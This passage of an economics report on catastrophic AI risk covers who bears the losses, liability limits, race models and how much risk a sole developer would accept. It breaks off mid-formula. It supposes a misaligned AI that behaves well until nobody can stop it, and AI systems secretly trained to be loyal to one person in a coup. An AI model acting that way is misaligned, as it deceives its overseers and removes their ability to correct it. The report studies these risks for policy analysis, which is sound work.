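Suppose a safety programme cost $10 billion and lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If each of 340 million Americans valued that reduction at $100,000, the programme would be worth $34 trillion to them. A director who owned 1% of the developer would bear $100 million of the cost. If fear for their own life were their only motive, they would approve the programme only if they valued their life at $10 billion or more. A very rich founder might value it that highly. A salaried director with no shares would have an easier decision, because other people would be paying. Jones says that the actions of AI laboratories involve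 "huge externalities", and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

Growiec and Prettner raise the possibility that expecting extinction makes people less willing to prevent it. People have less reason to save for the future if they think that they, or everyone, may die soon. The two dangers have the same effect on someone entirely selfish. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves worries less about their own death, because their children will enjoy whatever they leave behind, but extinction would kill the children too, so nothing would offset the loss.

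Suppose the risk of extinction rises from zero to 1% a year. A benefit 50 years away is then worth 61% as much as before to a family that stays the same size and cares equally about all its generations. Slow investments become less attractive, including those in preventing extinction, so extinction becomes more likely. Growiec and Prettner call this the paradox of doom.

They allow one exception, for people who believe that a measure will lower the risk. Those people can expect a safer future once they adopt it, so they become patient again. That exception probably covers most of what a sole developer could do about its own AI. In Jones's baseline, where spending reduces the danger, doubling the initial risk to 2% raises recommended spending from 15.8% of GDP to 23.2%. The paradox seems more likely to affect people who have no control over the risk, such as an engineer who expects a rival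 to build the dangerous system anyway.

### People who may never be born

Bostrom's estimates and Jones's baseline for safety spending count only people alive today. Leigh uses a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain what this leaves out. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, so extinction is terrible for the eight billion people it kills, but people who are never conceived lose nothing. The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of well-being, so extinction also destroys the value of every worthwhile life that would have followed.

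The person-affecting view fits most people's belief that a couple who decide not to have children haven't wronged anyone. It also gives weight to the people who would die while waiting for better medicine. The total view explains why killing everyone seems so much worse than killing 99% of people. On a strict person-affecting view, killing 99% is nearly as bad. But the total view also implies that an enormous population whose lives were barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happy one, which many people find hard to accept.

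Leigh finds it hard to believe that additional worthwhile lives have no value. About 100 billion people have lived so far, and trillions more could follow. Someone who accepts that future lives have value can still give them almost no weight by discounting them. At 5% a year, one life today outweighs eight billion lives 500 years from now, a conclusion that Leigh expects most people to reject.

If only living people count, the developer's self-interest is a better guide to acceptable risk than Grace's argument implies. The directors leave out both the deaths of billions of other people and the benefits those people would get from success. If everyone stood to gain and lose about as much as the directors do, these omissions would cancel out, and the directors would choose roughly the risk that suited the average person. They would take too much risk only if they stood to gain much more than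 most people from success or had much less life left to lose.

Counting future generations usually calls for more caution, but not always. With γ at 2, Jones finds that giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings unlimited wealth without longer lives. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. That result assumes society must use AI now or never. A sole developer can usually wait, and future generations lose little if the gains in lifespan come a few decades later.

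Extending Bostrom's timing formula suggests how long they might want it to wait. Suppose the lives of future generations matter, in total, a hundred times as much as the long lives that people alive today could gain, and that the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. An average living person who ignored future generations would launch within a year, at a risk of 19%. Someone who counted them would wait about 56 years, until the risk was below 0.1%, though other threats, such as nuclear war, would shorten the wait somewhat. At the death rate Bostrom assumes, three-quarters of the people alive today would die before the launch, probably including most of the directors who agreed to the delay.

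## The case that partial catastrophes fall on outsiders

If a developer causes human extinction, its directors die too, even if they count only a tiny part of the total loss. After a partial catastrophe, they may still be alive, rich and in charge. Their losses then depend on whether the damage reaches them and whether anyone can hold them accountable.

In the earlier example, a distant region's power grid, banks and food supply fail. If 300,000 people die and each life is valued at $10 million, the figure American agencies use, the deaths alone amount to a loss of $3 trillion.

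### How the loss can come back to the developer

The survivors could sue, but they would need a court with jurisdiction over the developer, evidence that its system caused their losses and, in many cases, proof that it had been negligent. This is difficult when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third runs it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the problem with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, after the European Union dropped a proposed directive on AI liability.

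Legislators sometimes make suing harder. California's SB 53 lost its liability provisions before it became law, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. The RISE Act, a Senate bill, would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in return for disclosing how they train their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The penalties in state frontier AI laws are also small. IAPP's *A view from DC* gives their caps as $1 million to $3 million per incident. SB 53 treats $1 billion of property damage as a catastrophe, so the highest cap would be 0.3% of the smallest such loss. A federal draft would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but a single violation would have to last almost three years for the penalties to reach $1 billion.

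A disaster can also drive away customers and investors without any lawsuit. A company whose share price depends on decades of expected profit has a lot to lose if people stop trusting its products. But a sole developer's customers can't switch to a competitor. Hospitals and banks that had rebuilt their work around its models might keep paying after a disaster abroad, because stopping would cost them more.

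Regulators could close the developer down, which would wipe out its future profits without anyone having to prove a particular victim's loss. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The threat of closure is more believable against one of five competing companies than against the only one, since closing the only one would leave every customer, perhaps including the army, without AI. A government may also hesitate to close its most valuable company over deaths in another country, whose people do not vote in its elections.

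Directors can be prosecuted personally, and bankruptcy doesn't protect them from prison. But prosecutors usually have to prove that a particular person intended the harm, knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it, which can be hard when hundreds of people may have helped release a model. Punishment also stops growing long before the harm does, so a director who faces life in prison for a thousand deaths faces little worse for a million.

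Some disasters would hurt the developer directly. A pandemic could infect its engineers, and a cyberattack on its home country could cut power to its data centres. But how much its directors suffer depends on where they live and how rich they are. Savings, private doctors and a second home would get them through many disasters that ruined their neighbours.

### The judgment-proof problem

Even if every legal obstacle disappeared, a court could not collect money that the developer did not have. *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a 1986 article by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analyses the behaviour of people who are judgment-proof, meaning that they own too little to pay what a court orders. It shows that such people, if liable for any harm they cause, tend to take too little care because they can lose no more than they own. They also take up dangerous activities too readily and have less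 reason to buy insurance, since much of it would cover losses they would never have to pay.

Suppose a developer has $1 trillion in assets and a 50% chance that a court holds it liable for a disaster. If the disaster causes $100 billion in harm, the developer's expected payment is $50 billion, or half the harm. If it causes $10 trillion in harm, the developer can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected payment is $500 billion, or a twentieth of the harm.

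| Harm | Developer's expected payment | Share of losses borne (θ) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | 50% |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | 5% |
| $100 trillion | $500 billion | 0.5% |

If q is the chance that the developer is held liable, A is its assets and H is the harm, then the developer's expected share of the harm, θ, is q when H is no larger than A, and qA/H when H is larger. Stronger liability laws raise q, but even if liability were certain, a developer with $1 trillion in assets would bear only a tenth of a $10 trillion harm.

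The limit also affects which precautions are worth the developer's money. If the $10 trillion disaster has a 1% chance of happening, eliminating that chance would save society $100 billion on average and the developer $5 billion. An emergency shutdown system that halved the damage would save society $50 billion on average and the developer nothing, because a $5 trillion disaster would still bankrupt it.

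These figures probably overstate what liability would make the company pay. Much of a technology company's $1 trillion value reflects profits that investors expect in future, and a disaster that destroyed those expectations would leave far less for the victims. The law doesn't normally make shareholders cover the rest, so adding damages to the fall in share price would count some of their losses twice.

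In the largest disasters, the directors' own lives are at stake. A plague that killed one person in ten at random would cause a loss of $8,000 trillion at $10 million a life, and a $1 trillion company could pay about a hundredth of 1% of that. But each director would have a one in ten chance of dying. From that point, the directors' own losses grow along with everybody else's, so the developer's private loss starts to rise and its share of the total stops falling. The developer therefore has least reason to prevent disasters whose losses far exceed its assets but which leave its directors unharmed, such as the ruin of the distant region. With an even chance of being held liable, it would expect to pay a sixth of the $3 trillion loss, and the survivors of a foreign famine would probably have no better than an even chance of holding it liable.

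### Firms that switch too soon

Bearing only part of the loss also makes firms hurry. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage they do will increase with the technology's power. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

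In this model, one representative firm in each sector decides when to switch. It keeps all its output as profit but bears only its private damages, which never exceed the damages to society. No firm is racing a rival, so the gap between private and social damages causes all of the excess haste.

A social planner would start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others slowly as evidence accumulated. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, half of the sectors that have switched could not switch back, and the damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The planner takes a little over 40 years to introduce the technology everywhere if it improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves 1.8 points faster. The planner goes more slowly when progress is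 faster because the possible damage also grows faster, while a short delay sacrifices little output compared with everything the technology will eventually produce.

Acemoglu and Lensman then assume that each firm bears only the square root of the social damages. If a firm's sector would do damage worth four times its output, the firm bears damage worth twice its output. By their formula, firms would finish switching in about 30 years in the slower case and 40 in the faster one, a decade or two before the planner would.

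A firm that bore only a twentieth of the damages would behave worse than that. The model assumes that private damages are large enough for every firm to give up the new technology after a disaster if it can. But if damages were five times output, this firm would lose only a quarter of its output. It would keep using the new technology during the disaster once that technology was more than a third better than the old one.

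Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. As Acemoglu and Lensman point out, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, so the platforms could be among the first to adopt the technology, though they should be the last. A uniform tax would delay every sector without changing the order. Governments could change the order by taxing each sector separately, or by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until it had a good enough record.

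The ideal tax covers the difference between the expected social and private damages. Firms pay it while they use the technology, before any disaster, so they can't escape it by going bankrupt later. In the slower case, a firm that bore two of the four units of damage would owe 71% of its output at the start and 19% after 30 years without a disaster. To set the tax, regulators would need a rough estimate of the damages in each sector.

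This model probably overstates how much firms hurry, because it assumes they keep all the value of what they produce, whereas a real AI developer collects only part of the value its customers get.

### Charging for disasters that nobody could pay for

In the 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to make developers count harms too large to compensate. Weil argues that courts should award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss, after survivable accidents that could easily have been much worse. The award would stand in for the damages that no court could collect after the worse outcome.

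Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, and its developer, again worth $1 trillion, would certainly be liable for either. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion, but the developer counts only $1 billion of it. A court could make up the missing $9 billion by adding $90 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened, because that accident has a one in ten chance of happening. The developer could pay the total of $91 billion, so it would have to take the threat seriously.

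American law would have to change before courts could do this. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil proposes dropping that requirement in these cases. The award in the example is also 90 times the victim's compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

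The right punitive award is also hard to determine. If the chance of the disaster were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award should be $9 billion, and a jury would have to choose between those figures without ever having seen such a disaster. At $10 million a life, a 0.1% risk of extinction would call for an award of $800 trillion, which again no developer could pay. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, but insurers could not pay that much either.

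The proposal depends on small accidents happening first and having the same causes as large ones. A misaligned system might behave well until nobody could stop it, so there would be no earlier accident to sue over. A developer might also correct the faults that lead to lawsuits and leave the deeper problem alone. Weil wants the size of the award to reflect how closely an accident is related to the greater danger. That would discourage superficial repairs, but it can't help if no small accident happens first.

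Heavy liability may also deter useful inventions. Joshua Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. But a liability law for dangerous AI would be meant to slow some development, and we can't tell from a count of patents whether the missing inventions were the dangerous ones.

Tan thinks liability works best for survivable events and wants developers to place capital in an escrow account, or in a catastrophe bond held by a separate legal entity, before releasing an AGI. The developer would get the money back after a safe deployment. A developer that deployed without an independent safety certificate would forfeit the money, even if nothing went wrong.

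In Tan's two-player race, the deposit has to be twice the loss that each player would suffer. A developer with no rival already counts its own loss, so in the same equations the deposit need only equal the loss to everyone else. Even that may be more than the developer has. A deposit stops it from spending or hiding its money, but a company worth $1 trillion cannot post $10 trillion. Tan accepts that full collateral against global ruin is impossible and argues that a smaller deposit would still make the developer more careful. How much more safety results would depend on the inspectors, because the developer forfeits the deposit if it lacks a certificate and could keep it by satisfying a lax inspector.

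American lawmakers and campaigners returned to liability in 2026. In July the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model strict liability bill, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken care. It would also allow class actions and cancel contracts that force others to cover a developer's costs. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

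As Hashim and colleagues summarise it, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to cover a system that attacks a power grid without being told to, but it may not cover a model that follows a terrorist's instructions. According to a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would also create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the act's measures would not apply for 18 months.

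Laws like these make a developer more likely to be liable without increasing what it can pay. Another proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would also draw on the money of the developer's customers. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a business that uses an AI system might be held liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Victims would be more likely to get some compensation, but the developer would become more careful only if its customers, worried about their own liability, insisted on safer models, which is hard for customers with only one supplier.

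### Catastrophes that benefit the developer

The developer loses at least a little in each disaster described so far, but it could gain from others. If AI put millions of people out of work, part of their lost wages would become the developer's revenue. In a more extreme case, the people who control the most capable AI could use it to take over a government. Most of the population could survive but permanently lose their political freedom, while the developer's leaders gained more than any market could offer them.

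The private loss is then negative, and no level of risk deters the developer. Suppose its leaders value ordinary success at 100, ending up in control of the country at 50, and not building at 0. Building is worth 85 to them if there is a 30% chance that the project ends in a takeover, and still worth 55 if the chance is 90%. They would give up something to avoid the takeover, because they prefer ordinary success, but they would never cancel the project over it. If they valued control at 150, they would have a reason to make the takeover more likely.

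The remedies for other disasters all fail here, because leaders who control the state also control its courts, regulators and prosecutors. Only the danger of failing remains to deter them. If control is worth 50 to the leaders and a failed attempt, which would lead to prison or death, is worth -450, they need a better than 90% chance of success before they try.

Advanced AI could improve those odds. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did those jobs would remove that check, especially if someone had secretly trained them to be loyal to one person. A sole developer would face less resistance than a developer with rivals, because nobody else would have comparable systems to detect or oppose a takeover.

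### States and joint projects

A state that builds frontier AI can pay far more compensation than a company because it can tax and borrow, but it is much harder to force a state to pay. In many countries, people can sue the government only where it has agreed to let them, and the regulators and prosecutors who might punish a company work for the same state. If the state does pay, the money comes from taxpayers, not from the officials who took the risk.

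On the other hand, a state's own people are among the victims of any worldwide disaster. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and produces about a quarter of its output. If a $10 trillion economic disaster hit every country in proportion to its output, Americans would lose about $2.5 trillion, five times what the company in the earlier example would expect to pay. An American government that answered to its voters would have a stronger reason than the company to prevent this disaster. It would have less reason to prevent one that killed people in proportion to population, and perhaps very little reason to prevent one confined to the distant region. Leaders who don't have to win elections may ignore much of the harm at home as well.

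States have to fear retaliation from foreign governments, which companies mostly don't. If a state caused a disaster that ruined another country, particularly one with nuclear weapons, it could face sanctions or military action. The threat is weaker if the state has a monopoly on the most powerful AI, and weaker still if the ruined country is poor and has no strong allies.

A joint project includes more of the potential victims, but its voting rules determine how much their losses count in its decisions. In the nine-country project that Forethought proposes, the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Japan would be a founding member, but on most questions it could not stop the United States from accepting the risk of a disaster confined to Japan. If members also paid compensation in proportion to their votes, the United States would pay 52% of the damages from risks that it could approve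 alone.

Membership in the project should do more to prevent a seizure of power. Other member countries would have their own people inside the project, so one country's leaders would find it harder to take control of the AI unnoticed. Countries outside the project would have no such protection if the members agreed to dominate them together.

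## The case that rivalry matters more than who bears the loss

A developer that would die in a disaster may still take the risk if it expects a rival to cause the same disaster anyway. Holding back wouldn't save the developer, so fear for its own life gives it no reason to wait. If that is right, the difference between extinction and a partial catastrophe matters little during a race, and developers take risks mainly for the prize for finishing first.

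### How shared ruin drops out

Tan put this argument into a model, which he first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. Two players, who could be the United States and China, are each able to deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let W be the value of an AGI that works, I the investment needed to deploy it, p the chance that it causes a disaster, and D the amount each player loses in a disaster. If coming second is worth nothing, the payoffs are:

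- Leader: (1 − p)W − pD − I
- Follower: −pD

The disaster is worldwide, so the follower's expected loss, pD, is the same as the leader's, even though the follower has deployed nothing. A player that expects its rival to deploy at any moment will deploy first if leading is better than following. The leader's payoff minus the follower's is (1 − p)W − I, because the pD terms cancel. Racing players therefore deploy once W exceeds I/(1 − p), however large D is.

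A player without a rival would compare leading with doing nothing, which is worth 0, so it would still count its own ruin. A social planner would count the ruin of both players. The table gives the three thresholds when the investment is 10, each player would lose 100 in a disaster, and the AGI has an 80% chance of working.

| Who decides | Formula | Deploys once AGI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
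| Racing players | I/(1 − p) | 12.5 |
| A player weighing its own ruin | (I + pD)/(1 − p) | 37.5 |
| A social planner | (I + 2pD)/(1 − p) | 62.5 |

If the AGI is worth 20, the leader's payoff is −14 and the follower's is −20. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect to lose. A worse disaster widens the range. If each player stood to lose 1,000, a player weighing that loss would wait until the AGI was worth 262.5, while racing players would still deploy at 12.5.

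The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a shorter version of the argument for general readers, compares AGI to a product with a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would build it in a normal market, but a state might if the prize were the whole world and the alternative were losing its sovereignty. Waiting protects nobody in Tan's race. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't strike either, so the fear of retaliation gives both states a reason to wait.

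The model also implies that racing players would treat extinction and a distant disaster alike. If a disaster would ruin a faraway region but leave both players unharmed, D is 0 for each of them, and they still deploy at 12.5. A loss affects the race only if it falls more heavily on whoever deploys. For example, if a court could make the leader pay an extra 50 after a disaster, the racing threshold would rise to 25. No court would survive extinction, so a partial catastrophe could restrain a racing developer more than extinction would, provided its victims could make the developer pay.

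Sharing the prize would also slow the race. If the follower received a quarter of the AGI's value, the racing threshold would double to 25. At a share of 40%, it would reach 62.5, the planner's threshold. At 50%, neither player would invest to go first, since the follower would receive just as much without investing.

Fear of ruin can even make a player hurry if it thinks its rival is less careful. Suppose a player would lose 100 in a disaster, and puts the chance of one at 20% if it deploys and 25% if its rival does. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 5, so it deploys once the AGI is worth 6.25. If it stood to lose 200, it would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and names Amodei, Musk and Altman among the leaders who have justified speed in this way. At most one rival can be right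 that it is the most careful, even if all of them believe it.

### Whether a warning shot would slow the race

A warning shot is a partial catastrophe that alerts people to a greater danger. Tan's examples include a trading program that sets off a worldwide financial crash, a system that cuts off power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid, and a group that uses an open-source model to make a new pathogen. Some people expect such an event to be AI's Chernobyl and frighten governments into cooperating.

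Tan expects it to change little by itself. The players might conclude that a full disaster would be worse than they had thought, but that would only raise D, which doesn't affect the racing threshold. Players who distrust their rivals' safety work would hurry even more.

But a warning shot would probably also raise the players' estimate of p, the chance of disaster. If they now put it at 50% instead of 20%, the racing threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20, because the winner would have a working AGI only half the time. A player weighing its own ruin would wait until the AGI was worth 120. The warning would delay deployment a little but greatly widen the range of AGI values at which players deploy against their own interests. If the AGI were already worth 50, racing players would deploy it both before and after the warning.

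Tan accepts that a severe enough disaster could indirectly lead governments to impose liability on whoever deploys or to make the winner share the prize. It could also lead each player to believe that the other was now willing to stop, in which case the ruin would no longer cancel out of each player's decision.

### When holding back makes everyone safer

The cancellation requires the rival's AGI to be just as dangerous and the rival to be certain to deploy it. Suppose instead that if the first player holds back, the rival deploys with probability m and otherwise nobody deploys. The expected catastrophe loss from holding back then falls from pD to mpD, and the threshold for deploying becomes (I + (1 − m)pD)/(1 − p).

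| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Threshold if each player would lose 100 | Threshold if each player would lose 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

With the larger loss, even a one in ten chance that the rival would hold back triples the threshold. The cancellation is therefore most fragile when the possible loss is enormous, as with extinction, because a player that stands to lose everything has a lot to gain from even a small chance that both sides will stop.

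Waiting can also help when the rival is certain to deploy eventually. In Tan's model, safety research makes AGI less dangerous over time, but the model compares leading and following at a single moment. If the rival would deploy later, after the risk had fallen from 20% to 15%, the first player's threshold would be 18.75 instead of 12.5.

In the stag hunt described in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both powers can pause, so the ruin doesn't cancel out when a power compares building with pausing. Whether a mutual pause can last doesn't depend on how much each power fears losing the race, because neither loses while both are pausing. The essay's author adds in a comment that if the loser's AGI could also cause doom, building second would add to the danger. At high enough levels of risk, a power would then do best to pause even if its rival were building.

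Tan's players have an AGI ready to deploy, but *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models an earlier choice, when countries can still influence how dangerous the AGI will be. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by neglecting safety. Exactly one will succeed, and its AGI will be more dangerous if it hurried. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, both countries tend to hurry. When the risks are greater, they may still hurry, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

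Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Tan's in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, because firms in their model can lower the hazard by pausing while safety research catches up. A leader that slows down reduces the danger even if its rival keeps racing behind it.

Suppose the leader's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its capability, and safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm. The leader is level with safety research and considers keeping pace with it for a hundredth of a unit of time before racing again. The delay would leave the leader slightly less capable than if it had raced throughout, which would reduce its later profits by 1%. If the hazard of racing is 1.5 per unit of time, the delay would also avoid a 1.5% chance of losing all of those profits. It is then worthwhile even if the rival never slows down, so two firms that always race cannot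 be in equilibrium. At a hazard of 0.5, the delay would avoid only a 0.5% chance of that loss, which would not justify giving up 1% of profits. High risk therefore rules out perpetual racing, whereas in Tan's model a larger disaster has no effect on perpetual racing.

The leader can reduce the danger by slowing down only if it is actually ahead. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other advances the frontier just as fast, so the danger is unchanged. This is the situation Tan describes. But the firm that kept racing is now the leader and has its own reason to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh use this to show that a firm can pause and rely partly on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. Tan's follower has no such protection, because the leader can't slow down after it has deployed.

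Fudenberg and Koh's model fits better if developers release a series of increasingly risky systems and have time to react between releases. Tan's is closer to a final decision about a single system that could settle the contest, with a rival only weeks behind.

It also matters whether rivals can see and trust each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can't restart once they stop. In the model, a higher hazard makes firms stop earlier if each can see at once when the other has stopped. Beyond a certain point, a firm left racing alone would rather stop, so either firm can stop first and expect the other to follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger continues, so they may both race until a disaster occurs.

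They then suppose that each firm suspects the other of being a type that never stops. In a simple version where each firm is willing to stop at once if the other does, firms with low trust always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they might either race to disaster or stop immediately. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Tan's result resembles the low-trust case, because the player assumes its rival will go ahead.

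Tan is less hopeful about transparency because, near the end of the race, a player that could see its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Fudenberg and Koh worry more about secrecy. In one version of the analysis in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, new models stay hidden until release, so a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds. At moderate levels of risk, firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

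### The value of a month

In Gan's model, rivalry can produce a fast race even if the ruin doesn't cancel out. A lab that holds back makes everyone safer, but it also becomes less likely to win the prize.

The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes this period lasts 18 months if labs put half of their computing power into making AI more capable. The hazard comes from using models that are already dangerous and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both sources of hazard. In the main example, a year of it cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds.

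The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%.

Delay gives safety research more time, but it also means more months spent with dangerous models. Gan's "value of a month", V, is the net fall in cumulative hazard, H, when development takes a month longer. A V of 1% means that the extra month lowers H by 0.01. V would be negative if safety research produced nothing, because slowing down would only prolong the danger. With Gan's numbers, V is high when labs are racing and falls as they slow down, so they keep slowing until another month is no longer worth what they give up for it.

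Under a common rule, all the labs finish together and a delay doesn't affect anyone's chance of winning. The only cost is that the rewards arrive later. If r is the monthly discount rate, the labs should keep slowing down until

V = r.

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month. A lab in a race faces a higher cost and a smaller benefit. With N labs, its own research creates only 1/N of the total hazard, so if it alone takes another month, H falls by V/N. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. The cost of that is κ(N − 1)π/N, where κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The lab stops slowing down when V/N equals r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

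V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's main example has three labs, with κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. A one-month lead raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35%, which is worth 2.5% of its total stake. Getting its rewards a month earlier is worth another 0.25%. For a lab to benefit from delaying a month on its own, the delay would therefore have to lower the cumulative hazard by 2.75 percentage points. Since one lab's delay achieves only a third of what a delay by all three would, V has to be about 8.3%, which is 33 times the level at which labs under a common rule would stop slowing down.

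### How much of the danger comes from the contest

The race in Gan's example is faster than the common rule because labs compete for the prize and because each lab ignores the danger it poses to the others (the hazard externality). Gan removes these causes one at a time to see how much each contributes.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
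|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab ignores the danger to the others | 0.33% | 55 months | 11.8% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 11.8%, which is 91% of the total reduction. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for the remaining 39% of the reduction. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

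The order matters because the effects of rivalry and the externality multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large, including a better chance of winning the prize. This multiplier has little effect without rivalry, because speed then brings little benefit, and it disappears if the lab counts the whole hazard.

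The contest accounts for less of the gap when AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, which the common rule lowers to 3.8%. The contest then accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the externality accounts for more. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, labs would put more than half of their computing power into capability research even without a contest.

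In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. The researchers were not asked to assume full-speed development, which should increase the risk. Even so, someone who thinks the risk is that low has much less reason to blame rivalry.

All of the inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody measured how much a head start improves a lab's odds either. Gan assumed that racing labs would use half of their computing power for capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. Some of the contest's importance therefore comes from assuming a fast race and attributing its speed to the contest. If the prize made up a quarter of what the labs stood to gain instead of half, with κ unchanged, racing would carry a 49% risk, and removing the contest first would still close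 86% of the gap.

The common rule in the table is also extreme, because it would require labs to spend almost nothing on capability research for nearly six years. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 47%.

Even so, several of Gan's other results support the idea that rivalry is dangerous. Two racing labs would run a 53% risk, and four an 81% risk. If only one of three labs adopted the common rule's pace, the other two would reduce their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. One lab holding back does more good here than in Tan's race, but it achieves only about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would.

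Audits have a limited effect for a similar reason. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would raise their research share to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also controlled their speed.

Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would slow labs to the same pace as the common rule. Labs would have no contest to win, because none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also advance every other lab, so a lab deciding whether to speed up would have to weigh all the danger it added against its own gain. Real open-source releases would achieve less, because labs publish late and keep some findings private. They would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

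Gan's common rule ignores losses outside the labs, so the 91% is the contest's share of only the danger that the labs would want to remove for their own sake. A planner who counted the public's losses might want a risk much lower than 5.8%, and ending the race would not close that additional gap.

Tan's planner similarly leaves out losses to anyone but the two players. Suppose the disaster in the first example would also impose a loss of 1,000 on the rest of the world. A planner who counted that loss would wait until the AGI was worth 312.5. Removing the rival would raise a player's threshold only from 12.5 to 37.5, less than a tenth of the way to 312.5. In this example, rivalry explains why players act against their own interests, but most of the gap between their threshold and this broader planner's comes from losses to other people.

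## How much risk a sole developer would accept

A developer with no rival doesn't have to worry that someone else will go first, so the risk it accepts depends on how much it stands to gain and lose. Race models can show how much risk that is, but only after some changes, because most of them assume that a disaster ruins whoever causes it. The calculations below start with a simple comparison of gains and losses, then adapt three published models to a single developer. The adaptations are new to this report, and their numbers illustrate how the models behave but don't predict how dangerous AI will be.

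### Shares of the gain and the loss

Suppose a project brings society a total gain of G if it succeeds and a total loss of L if it ends in disaster, which happens with probability p. Society should go ahead if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which is the same as

p/(1 − p) < G/L.

The left side is the odds of disaster. A probability of 1%, for example, means odds of 1 to 99.

The developer receives a share *a* of the gain and bears a share θ of the loss. It goes ahead if (1 − p)*a*G is greater than pθL, or

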